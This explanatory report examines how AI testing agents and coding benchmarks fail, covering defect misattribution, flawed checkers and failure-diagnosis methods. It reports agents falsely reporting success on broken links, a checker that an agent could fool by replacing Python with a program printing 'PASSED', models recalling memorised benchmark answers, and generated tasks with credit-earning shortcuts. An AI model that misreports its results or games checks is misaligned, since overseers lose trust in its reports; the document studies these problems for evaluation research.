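ARIA's single agent was too quick to blame the product. Gao and colleagues found agents with the opposite bias, which they call *execution-bias attribution*. These agents blamed themselves, a habit that ordinary benchmarks encourage.

The GUITestBench benchmark has 143 tasks on 12 Android applications, and each task brings the agent to one of 26 real defects. In one to-do application, a button labelled "Clear Completed" doesn't remove the completed tasks. An agent called GUI-Owl pressed it, saw the tasks still there and attributed this to a misplaced click, so the defect was recorded only as the agent's own mistake.

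Other agents noticed even less. In one task, the agent has to open an application's Bitcoin support page to confirm that it loads, but the link does nothing. GUI-Owl tried the link twice, MAI-UI also pressed it, and both reported success. In another task, a button didn't respond, and GUI-Owl repeated the same swipe three times without treating the lack of response as a sign of a problem.

These agents were told to act like a test engineer and report anything that seemed wrong, but also to complete a navigation task without interrupting it because of a defect. Gao and colleagues blame the agents' training, which rewards finishing tasks. ARIA's single agent had to judge after every action whether the system had behaved correctly, and a verdict of "incorrect" ended the run. This difference in instructions may partly explain why the two groups of agents erred in opposite directions, although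 they also ran on very different models.

GUITester, which Gao and colleagues built in response, detects problems and explains them in separate steps. A Monitor checks the screen after each action and stops the subtask if something unexpected happens, without diagnosing the cause. A Reflector then reads the record of the subtask, including screenshots with every click marked, and decides whether the agent or the product was at fault. If a click landed on the button and nothing happened, the Reflector can rule out a misplaced click.

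While GUITester was testing a released version of the ESPN sports application, a pop-up unexpectedly closed when the agent clicked outside it, and the Reflector attributed this to the agent. A "Learn More" button inside the pop-up then did nothing, and the Reflector reported it as a defect.

ARIA withholds the history from the agent that judges, while GUITester provides it. The history can show that a click landed where it should have. But it can also mislead the agent when it is full of failed attempts unrelated to the action in question, as happened with ARIA's single agent.

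GUITester reached an F1 of 48.9%, compared with 33.4% for the best existing agent, when each system had three attempts at every task. With one attempt, the scores were 32.2% and 23.0%. The two systems differed in their models as well as their design. The existing agent was a single small model, while GUITester used that same model for clicking and added larger models to plan, monitor and explain. Azevedo and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of design better, because both of their designs used the same models.

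Every task in GUITestBench involves a defect, so the benchmark can't measure how often GUITester would report bugs in a working application. GUITester's failures suggest that it would report some. In the property application Zillow, an article took longer to load than the three seconds the system allows. GUITester tried the link again, got another blank page and reported a broken link. In the ESPN application, it tapped "UFC" and reached a section headed "MMA". The page was correct, because UFC is a mixed martial arts competition, but the Monitor didn't match the two terms and GUITester reported a navigation fault.

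A longer wait would have prevented the Zillow report. Gao and colleagues point out that it would also slow down every test and cause the agent to miss some real defects, namely glitches that last a fraction of a second.

### A reached goal can hide a broken control

An agent that works around a defect may not leave even a failed click in the record. Slack sums up the difference between scripts and agents as "Tests enforce journeys. Agents verify goals." In its runs, agents searched for a message by either clicking a suggestion or pressing Enter, and some reopened the search box while others continued from the existing results.

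Only about a fifth of these runs followed the same sequence, even after Slack excluded trivial differences by ignoring waits and screenshots and treating equivalent ways of entering text as the same action. Most of the different routes reached the right result.

Suppose a product's search suggestions stop working, and the agent uses them in one run out of five. In the other four, it presses Enter instead and the test passes. A team that runs the test once will probably see a pass, while five runs may produce one failure and four passes, which look just like the results of an unreliable agent. Rerunning a failed test until it passes, a common remedy for unreliable tests, would remove the only evidence of the bug.

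Slack was measuring reliability and cost, so its runs show how an agent could hide a broken control but not how often this happens. The risk is smaller if the test specifies the route. For example, an instruction to click the first suggestion tests the suggestion too, as long as the agent follows the instruction and the checker reviews its actions as well as the final screen. However, specifying the route removes some of the flexibility that lets an agent cope with a redesigned page.

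### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

An agent may also correctly report a failure without having noticed the defect. In the marketplace test with the missing Cancel button, an agent that gets lost on the way to the listing and gives up will return "fail". This matches the human tester's verdict, even though the agent never saw the listing.

Chevrot and colleagues designed a measure for this in 2025, using their 113 test cases. Ordinary accuracy is the share of tests on which the agent's verdict matches the human's. What they call *true accuracy* counts a correct fail only if the agent also stopped at the same step as the human:

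true accuracy = (correct passes + correct fails at the right step) / all tests.

An agent that stops too early has usually failed to operate the website or to confirm a result that was there. An agent that stops too late has approved a step it should have failed.

One study compared two agents running on GPT-4o. SeeAct-ATA puts everything into one prompt, while PinATA has separate components for planning, acting and checking. The study also reports the share of each agent's correct fails that happened at the wrong step, but those rates don't match the study's own formulas.

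| | Accuracy | True accuracy | Wrong-step rate as printed | Wrong-step rate implied by the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinATA | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.11 | about 0.26 |
| SeeAct-ATA | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 | about 0.6 |

Accuracy is higher than true accuracy only because it includes correct fail verdicts given at the wrong step. The results for the three websites imply about 12 such cases among PinATA's roughly 46 correct fails (26%), and about 15 among SeeAct-ATA's 24. If the printed rates are correct, true accuracy should be higher, at about 0.67 for PinATA and 0.48 for SeeAct-ATA. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which set of numbers is wrong.

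If the published accuracies are right, PinATA caught about two thirds of the failing tests at the correct step, well below its sensitivity of 88%. A tendency to fail tests wrongly can raise sensitivity. The failing tests are edited versions of passing ones and share most of their steps, so the mistakes that cause false alarms in passing tests also occur in failing tests, where they count as successes.

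Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern. With it, PinATA had its highest sensitivity but its lowest specificity, and its true accuracy was 0.58, slightly lower than with GPT-4o.

True accuracy can't detect when an agent skips a check in a passing test, as Chevrot and colleagues acknowledge. A passing test has no step at which the agent should stop, so an agent that skips a check and passes the test still gets full credit.

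On 26 tests, PinATA disagreed with the human tester no matter which of three models it used. In 17 of these, the agent couldn't perform an action or see part of the screen. For example, it had no way to open a second browser tab, and its screenshots left out pop-up windows because the harness built the screenshots from the page's code. In another of the 17, the agent typed a place name all at once, so the list of suggestions never appeared. In the remaining nine tests, the agent checked results incorrectly in four and departed from the test's instructions in five.

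The models in this experiment are long out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of judgement, but even a better model can't see a pop-up that the harness leaves out of the screenshot.

### Reaching, triggering and detecting

The step at which an agent stops is a crude clue to what went wrong. In *GUITestScape*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead check, for each defect, whether the agent *reached* the screen where the defect can occur, *triggered* the defect, and *detected* it by recognising the result as wrong and reporting it.

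In the "Clear Completed" example, an agent that never opens the to-do list has failed to reach the defect, and one that opens the list but doesn't press the button has failed to trigger it. GUI-Owl opened the list and pressed the button but then blamed its own click, so it failed only at detection. An ordinary benchmark score would treat all three agents alike, although the first two need better exploration and the third needs better judgement. For faults that are visible as soon as the screen opens, such as overlapping text, the question of whether the agent triggered the defect doesn't apply.

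GUITestScape contains 508 defects in 61 Android applications. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much newer than the models in the earlier benchmarks. Detection was still the weakest stage, and the best model's recall was only 57%. The GUITAR-Bench results are consistent with this.

To test detection fairly, the benchmark defines correct behaviour for each scenario, based on the developers' own material. Its example is a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen after submission, which is intended in one application but a navigation fault in another.

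GUIJudge, a separate AI judge that scores the agents, also uses those written criteria. It first picks out the parts of a run that bear on the criterion, then decides whether a defect appeared and whether the agent reported it. On runs that people had labelled, it recognised 97% of the correct detections. When Chen and colleagues removed the selection step and gave the judge the whole run, the figure fell to 77%. This supports giving a judge more to look at than ARIA's Evaluator, which sees a single action, but less than ARIA's single-agent rival, which saw everything.

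Adding GUIJudge's checks to existing agents also improved their detection without retraining. Part of that gain may come from the written criteria, which describe what the application is supposed to do. A team without such criteria should expect a smaller improvement.

The three questions classify missed bugs but not false alarms. When an agent reports a slow page as a broken link, there is no defect to reach, trigger or detect, so someone has to read the record of the run to work out what the agent misunderstood.

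## Benchmark failures caused by the task or the checker

A benchmark counts every failed run against the agent, even when the task or the checker is at fault. In 2026, audits of several widely used benchmarks found many such faults.

### How correct work fails

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent gets a program's code and a written report of a problem, known as an issue, and has to fix the problem. The checker is usually a set of tests, hidden from the agent, that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Before accepting a task, the benchmark's builders confirm that the original code fails the tests and that the developers' fix, known as the reference fix, passes. This proves that one solution can pass, but other correct solutions may still fail.

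Agents often fail benchmark tasks because the tests require something that the instruction leaves out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, agents use the name of its folder, "Sample.app". The hidden test expects "Sample" because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending, but the instruction doesn't mention removing it. In another task, the instruction and the test contradict each other about the type of input a function takes.

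Tasks can also break over time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Twelve of these had broken since release because a software package, online service or web page had changed. Rerunning the reference solution exposes this kind of fault, because that solution now fails too.

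A missing dependency can make a task impossible. One SWE-Bench Pro test needs a program called SoftHSM, which the builders had left out of the test machine. The machine skipped the test, and the checker counted it as a failure, whatever the agent had written. In other tasks, the checker couldn't install its tests if the agent had edited a data file that the installation also changed, even when a correct fix required editing that file. For this reason, 44 runs across two models failed.

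Timeouts are harder to classify. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, timed out. Buchanan and colleagues raised a time limit only where the reference solution had too little time, and it now has at least 1.5 times what it needs. Any remaining timeout counts against the agent, even though the agent has to work out a solution and the reference solution is already written. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, and most of that gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long. Many of those timeouts therefore came from a slow harness rather than a lack of ability.

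### Wrongly failed runs in OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld-Verified tests agents that operate a desktop computer, using a separate script to check the result of each task. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of its tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the runs. The researchers reviewed every pass by hand and found no incorrect ones.

Two labellers then reviewed the failures. One found 37 runs wrongly marked as failures, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. Where they disagreed, the script's result stood. The 34 agreed cases were roughly one in five of the recorded failures, and correcting them would raise the success rate to about 65%.

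One task was to identify the mountain in a photograph and rename the file after it. The agent correctly recognised Mount Hua and saved the file as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script's list of accepted names included "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but not the agent's version. *Shan* means mountain, so the agent's name and the accepted "Huashan Mountain" contain the same repetition. In another task, the agent changed the Chrome browser's language to Korean, as instructed. It used typed commands instead of the settings menu, and the script failed it.

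A third case is less clear. The agent had to add a column to a table in columns A and B of a spreadsheet. It put the new column in D, but the script checks only C. Cui and colleagues blame the instruction for not specifying a position. However, most people would put the new column directly beside the table, so a stricter labeller could reasonably call this agent error.

### The SWE-Gym audit

SWE-Gym is a collection of GitHub tasks for training coding agents. An agent earns a reward when its fix passes the hidden tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for tests that reject correct fixes.

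Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each check in the tests with the issue. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, coding agents running on both models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail. The researchers counted a task as faulty only if its tests rejected an alternative fix and the model that wrote the fix rated it a reasonable reading of the issue.

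By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged (55%) had a test that rejects valid work. About half of these tests checked for behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. Others depended on an unspecified function name, an exact piece of text or an arbitrary design choice. For example, one issue was a request to phase out a type of input in pandas, a data-analysis library. It included no wording for the warning to users, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the developers wrote.

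Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but someone must still judge whether the alternative was reasonable. Two authors checked 45 suspect requirements without seeing the models' labels and agreed that the issue and the code did not specify 33 of them. The 55% may therefore be too high. Counting only the 963 tasks that both models labelled faulty gives 48%.

Faults were much more common in tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, never solved in eight attempts. In a training sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. In the pool of 1,413 tasks from which the sample came, the figures were 71% and 18%. These percentages exclude faulty tasks that the researchers later repaired. The models that judged the tests were not given each task's solve rate, so they could not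 have based their judgments on low scores.

A zero score is therefore a good reason to inspect a task, but inspecting only the tasks with zero scores would miss most of the faulty ones. Of the 142 faulty tasks in the sample, 85 had been solved at least once. For instance, an attempt could pass by reproducing the developers' wording for the pandas warning.

### Repairing the task and trying again

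Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and they changed the tests in only one case. One task involved moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, moto raised no error when a user removed a permission that didn't exist, although Amazon's real service raises one. The issue gave the type of error but not its message, and the hidden test required the exact text "No policy is associated with the given resource." Qwen3.5-9B solved the task in none of eight attempts with the original issue, and in seven of eight after the researchers added a sentence giving this message.

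The number of passes per task rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight across 154 repaired tasks. The average change was 0.0 across 92 unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again.

This is stronger evidence than a label, which only records an opinion about why a run failed. The experiment works like the two-substitution test, except that it replaces the instruction and keeps the agent and the tests the same. If the model had been unable to write the fix, it would have kept failing. The 92 unchanged tasks are a control for chance, since a task that scored badly by chance would probably improve when measured again, even without a repair.

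The average covers only the 184 repairs, out of 588 attempted, that passed the researchers' quality checks. An added requirement can also make a task easier. In one repair, the new text had to name the function that the test calls, which told the agent where to make the fix. That task also rose from zero to seven passes, and some of the improvement may have come from the hint.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers removed the suspect checks from the tests and reran the remaining tests on code that had already failed. On 20 tasks where they could remove every suspect check, 153 of 515 failed attempts (30%) now passed, so these attempts had failed only because of the suspect checks. The other 70% still failed something else, so a fault in a task doesn't explain every failure on it.

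Repairs to other benchmarks had similar effects. When Dan and colleagues stated that "Sample.app" should become "Sample", all five systems they compared solved a task that every earlier set-up had failed. In Terminal-Bench, the pass rates of five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50% after repairs, mainly to the checker.

### Sorting task faults from model faults

Most benchmark builders can't run experiments like these on every failure. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure. Each of its 115 tasks asks an agent to add the features that a real software project introduced in its next version. Before the builders accept a task, a strong, a middling and a weak agent attempt it. Experts then read the trajectories and test results and attribute each failure to either the task or the model.

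| Side | Type of failure | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Instruction gap | The instruction omits behaviour that the tests check |
| Task | Brittle test | The test is stricter than the instruction, for example about internal details |
| Task | Environment issue | A package or setting that the task needs is missing |
| Task | Grading error | The scoring program weights or groups the tests wrongly |
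| Model | Design failure | The structure of the agent's solution doesn't match the specification |
| Model | Implementation bug | The structure is right but the code contains errors |
| Model | Debugging failure | The agent finds an error but runs out of turns before correcting it |

The builders repair any task faults, confirm that the reference solution still passes, and let the agents try again. They repeat this until they find no more task faults. Of the 115 tasks, 45 needed repairs, with an average of 3.1 rounds each.

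To test the procedure, two labellers independently classified 40 runs as task-side or model-side failures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The scheme has no label for a run that fails for both reasons, although the SWE-Gym results suggest that such runs are common. It also has no label for missing evidence, unlike the scheme in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 failed runs.

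### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Careful screening before release doesn't remove all these faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 GitHub tasks and keeping 500. Many AI companies then used it to report their models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

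The announcement, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
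- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. On such a task, a model that remembers the answer will beat an equally capable model that doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now marks its page on SWE-bench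 Verified "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Their figure is higher partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files, for example to stop the checker from running unrelated tests.

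### Could a better engineer have guessed?

Blaming a failure on incomplete instructions may excuse a weak agent. Instructions at work are rarely complete, and a capable engineer fills the gaps by reading the surrounding code and learning the project's conventions. Agents often struggle with this. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests from written requirements. Many of the tests ran successfully but missed faults that the developers' tests caught. At least 90% of those tests fell short where the requirement left the set-up or the expected result unclear. A benchmark could reasonably measure how well agents fill such gaps.

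In their audit, Zhang and colleagues didn't count a requirement as missing if an agent could infer it from the code. OpenAI's standard is whether a requirement is "reasonably inferable", and its AI reviewers could inspect the code to decide.

Some judgements were still difficult. One SWE-Gym issue, from the medical-imaging library MONAI, reports that a function mishandles "a numpy array with 0 dims", meaning an array that holds a single value. The hidden test also calls the function with an ordinary integer. One of the two AI models rated this unfair because the issue reports a problem only with arrays. The other rated it fair because the issue identifies the underlying cause and demonstrates it with an integer. An engineer who investigated the cause might well have fixed both cases.

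Even a highly skilled engineer couldn't have known the exact wording of the pandas warning, because its developers hadn't written it yet. The moto message is a less clear case, since an engineer could perhaps have triggered the error on Amazon's real service and copied the text.

Giving the original instructions to competent engineers and counting how many pass would answer the objection directly. Dan and colleagues ran a similar test on the instructions they repaired. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix worked from the new text, and the researchers kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This shows the new instructions are sufficient. Nobody ran the same trial on the old ones, so we don't know how many engineers would have guessed what was missing.

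Comparing several agents takes less work. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers electrical engineering, recommends suspecting the task first when every agent fails it in the same way. In one case, three agents with correct physics failed because of a physics error in the checker. The benchmark builders' own test had missed the error because they had derived the reference solution from the same code as the checker. Agents can also fail in the same way because they share a weakness, so the builders confirmed faults in their task descriptions by correcting them and watching the agents recover.

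Faulty tasks can lower strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores. Repairs to RoadmapBench helped the strongest of three models most. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 19.1% of tasks solved to 30.4%, while Kimi K2.5 rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. This difference is partly due to task selection, because Xu and colleagues accepted a task only when stronger and weaker models scored differently on it. But Terminal-Bench shows a similar pattern. Its two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs, most of which were to hard tasks that weak agents rarely solve.

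### Checkers that pass bad work

Checkers also make the opposite mistake. Some of those lower scores come from tasks that Buchanan and colleagues made stricter because the old checkers had been giving credit for wrong solutions.

Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 distinct fixes that passed the tests in their audited tasks and found that 26.1% were wrong. They counted a fix as wrong only if both AI models rejected it and a short program confirmed that it broke something that worked before. This method misses fixes that are merely incomplete, so the true share is probably higher.

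In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to add a cache. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes. The benchmark's original checker also ran on the same virtual machine as the agent, so an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED".

*Veritas* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in newer benchmarks. In DeepSWE, the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference fix after the auditors had removed part of it. MCP-Atlas uses an AI model as its checker, and on 72 of 500 tasks the model gave a different verdict when run again on the same input.

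An audit that reviews only failed runs can only raise an agent's score, because it can find successes that the checker rejected but not failures that the checker passed. Cui and colleagues also reviewed passed runs, so they could tell that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed no bad work in the runs they reviewed.

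## Finding the cause of a single failed run

With one failed run and no label, a tester can make some of the comparisons behind the two-substitution test. The checks that take the least effort come first. The tester compares the verdict with the evidence, rules out the environment and the task as causes, reproduces the failure, and only then changes one part at a time.

Suppose the agent in the online shop moves a delivery to 14 May, clicks Save, and reports a bug because no confirmation message appears.

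### Checking the verdict

The recording of a failed run may show that the agent clicked beside a button or overlooked a message visible in a screenshot. Either would make the failure an agent error. But the recording can miss a message that appeared briefly between two screenshots.

The shop's server log and database don't depend on what the agent saw:

| Server log | Delivery date in the database | What probably happened |
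|---|---|---|
| No request arrived | Unchanged | The click missed, or the button is dead |
| A request arrived and ended in an error | Unchanged | The product failed, or a service it needs was down |
| A request for 14 May succeeded | 14 May | The save worked, so only the message is in doubt |
| A request for 14 May succeeded | Unchanged | The product reported success without saving |

The last row is strong evidence of a product bug, but the first does not help identify the cause. The tester cannot determine from any log whether the shop is required to show a message. The tester should copy these records before doing anything else, because a rerun will change the same order.

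### Ruling out the environment and the task

If unrelated tests failed in the same few minutes, the network or the test server is a likely cause. Otherwise, the tester checks that the account can sign in and that the order exists, then restores the starting data. An environment that works now may still have been faulty during the run. A product bug can also overload a server.

The tester checks the task by looking for a requirement that supports each expected result. In a benchmark, they can also rerun the reference solution, but a pass doesn't rule out a fault in the task, as the SWE-Gym repairs showed.

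### Reproducing the failure

Next, the same agent repeats the test several times on the same build, from the same starting data. Some results will still change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model produce its most probable output every time, and 113 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. The overall pass rate can stay the same even when individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time.

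When runs of the same task get different scores, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the environment caused the difference, because a reset doesn't guarantee identical conditions. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 with the same model. The paper attributes the difference to the agent because every run started from the same reset environment. But *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) found that two clean resets of a desktop computer, one minute apart, already differed in the first screenshot. Loading times and unrelated pop-ups then changed what the agent saw. Two of the runs in *GUI-HARVEST* matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

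If a run passes on the second attempt, the product may still have a bug. Repeated failure at the same step suggests a stable cause, but that cause could be the agent always misreading the same icon.

### Changing one part at a time

| Change | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded clicks and typing without the model | If the actions were correct and the test still fails, the model's choices aren't to blame | Incorrect actions fail again whether or not the product works |
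| Use another model in the same harness | A pass proves that the test can succeed on this build | A second failure may come from a weakness both models share |
| Use the same model in another harness | A pass points to the first harness's screenshots, tools or timing | The second harness may have avoided a real bug |
| Ask a person to follow the written steps | A failure makes agent error an unlikely explanation on its own | A pass doesn't separate the model from its harness |
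| Run an earlier build, or one known to be correct | A pass there and a failure here point to a difference between the builds | The difference may be intended, and an earlier build may contain the same bug |

In the shop, a short script could click the centre of the Save button and record the screen continuously for five seconds. If no request reaches the server, the button is broken. If the message appears and vanishes after one second, the failure has a shared cause. If the script works on yesterday's build but not today's, developers can test the builds in between, halving the range each time, to find the change responsible.

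A replay is only useful if it returns the program to the same state, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved data exactly and always behaved like one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. A tester who only compares two replays would miss this. However, none of the differences changed the final result in this experiment, and no AI model was choosing the actions.

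The effect of a change may not carry over to other agents. *When Agents Fail* (2026) combined different models with four harnesses and found that the ranking of the harnesses varied by model.

### How much repeated failures prove

Suppose 5% of the features under test have a bug. The agent fails 95% of tests on features with a bug and 30% of tests on features without one. In 2,000 tests, it would fail 95 of the 100 tests on features with a bug and 570 of the 1,900 on features without one. Only 95 of those 665 failures are on features with a bug, so one failure raises the probability of a bug from 5% to 14%.

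If the agent fails *n* times and the runs are independent, the probability becomes

P(bug) = (0.05 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.05 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.30ⁿ).

Three independent failures raise the probability of a product bug from 14% to 63%, because an agent rarely fails three times in a row on a feature that works. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at 14%. For example, three agents that all misread the same icon will fail the same 570 tests of working features, so the second and third failures add no information.

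Independence also matters when a rerun passes. Under the same assumptions, one failure followed by one independent pass lowers the probability of a bug to about 1%. That figure assumes a bug causes a failure 95% of the time, so it is far too low for an intermittent bug, which causes failures less often.

Agents built on similar models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. More accurate models also had more of their errors in common. Models from different developers also share some errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that questions every model got wrong were more than twice as common as predicted by a statistical model that already allowed for correlated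 errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

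If three testing agents behaved like a single agent 39% of the time and independently the rest of the time, three failures would raise the probability of a bug to about 26%, well below 63%. The 39% is only illustrative, because judging sentences is different from operating software. People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs Kohli used.

Agents that share a harness can also fail together because they receive the same incomplete screenshots. A second opinion is therefore more useful from a different developer's model in a different harness, and more useful still from a script or a person. In its reruns, ARIA passed doubtful verdicts from one Claude model to another in the same harness, so the second verdict was probably far from independent.

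### Requiring four votes before an alert

A team can also reduce false alarms by requiring several judges to agree. Long and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of having their tool, LogicHunter, report a bug only when all four sessions of its AI judge call it one.

For their 1,000 labelled failures, 28 of them genuine bugs, the published rates imply these counts:

| | Without the four-vote rule | With the rule |
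|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 24 | 20 |
| False alarms | 12 | 2 |
| Real bugs missed | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| Recall | 85.7% | 71.4% |

The rule filtered out ten false alarms but also four real bugs. That is worthwhile if each report interrupts a busy developer, but not if a missed bug could cause customers to lose data.

All four sessions use GPT-5-mini, and the results suggest that their verdicts are far from independent. If each session independently had an 86% chance of recognising any given bug, all four would agree on only about 15 of the 28 bugs, but they agreed on 20. Independent sessions with a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would almost never all make the same mistake, but these four did so twice. The same cases are probably easy or hard for the model every time.

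A team could miss fewer bugs by sending split votes to a person instead of dismissing them. If all the reports the rule removed were split votes, reviewing 14 more failures would recover four bugs.

### Finding the step where the agent went wrong

If these checks point to the agent, its developers will want to know which step to fix. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for that step by trying corrections. An analyser model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Working forward from the first step, it proposes a small correction to one step at a time, without revealing the whole answer, and the agents continue from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the cause of the failure. AgenTracer also corrupts a step in successful runs and keeps the examples that then fail. Together, the two methods produced more than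 2,000 labelled runs.

A correction can appear to work by luck. The published procedure tries each step once and stops at the first success. If the agents would pass one rerun in five without any correction, a search through ten steps has an 89% chance of finding a "decisive" step even when no correction helps.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this with a placebo. They restore the state before the chosen step, substitute a corrected action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action. A diagnosis gets credit only for the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models improved success by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Canale and Soulis selected failures that agents tended to repeat, so the result is weak evidence about one-off slips.

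In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay the start of a successful run exactly, insert one error and let the run continue. They keep only errors that turn success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses this benchmark. The result is 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step, covering 18 kinds of error. These runs are useful for scoring automated diagnosis, but each has a single inserted cause, whereas a natural failure may build up over many steps.

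Rerunning agents is expensive, and an action such as sending an email can't be undone. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works from the recording of the failed run alone. The tool derives rules from the company's policies, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the run so far, then checks every step against them. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, AgentRx compared that number with its own count of the options in the tool's response. It logs every violation with its evidence, and an AI judge uses the log to choose the first failure the agent didn't recover from.

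Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 115 failed runs, each of which had taken people 20 to 24 minutes to label. It improved accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure by 23.6 percentage points, and in naming the type of failure by 22.9. Its judge still has to guess whether correcting that step would have changed the outcome. Its nine types of failure include a lost connection but not a tool that responds normally with wrong data, so that kind of product bug would have no proper label.

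*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation for a failure on new tasks. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report. ProbeAgent creates "sibling" tasks that also require a saved result but differ in other ways, such as using a database. If there are at least three siblings and the agent makes the same mistake in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes the mistake to the agent's general behaviour.

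Of 119 explanations tested this way, only 20 met that standard. Another 48 did not recur in any sibling, 26 recurred too rarely, and 25 had fewer than three siblings. An explanation that doesn't recur may still be correct, since the mistake could depend on a detail of the original task. But the results suggest that one plausible explanation is not enough reason to retrain an agent. New tasks can also introduce faults. In 565 of 1,451 attempts to build one, reviewers found a shortcut that earned credit without doing the intended work.

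### Measuring when the run was lost

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's chance of success changed during failed runs, and compared the results with the steps that AI judges and a person had marked as the first mistake.

The *prefix value* of a step is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from there with its remaining steps. It starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at zero in a failed run. If an agent passes 50% of the time from step 5 but only 10% from step 6, step 6 lowered its chance of success by 40 percentage points. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the researchers could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

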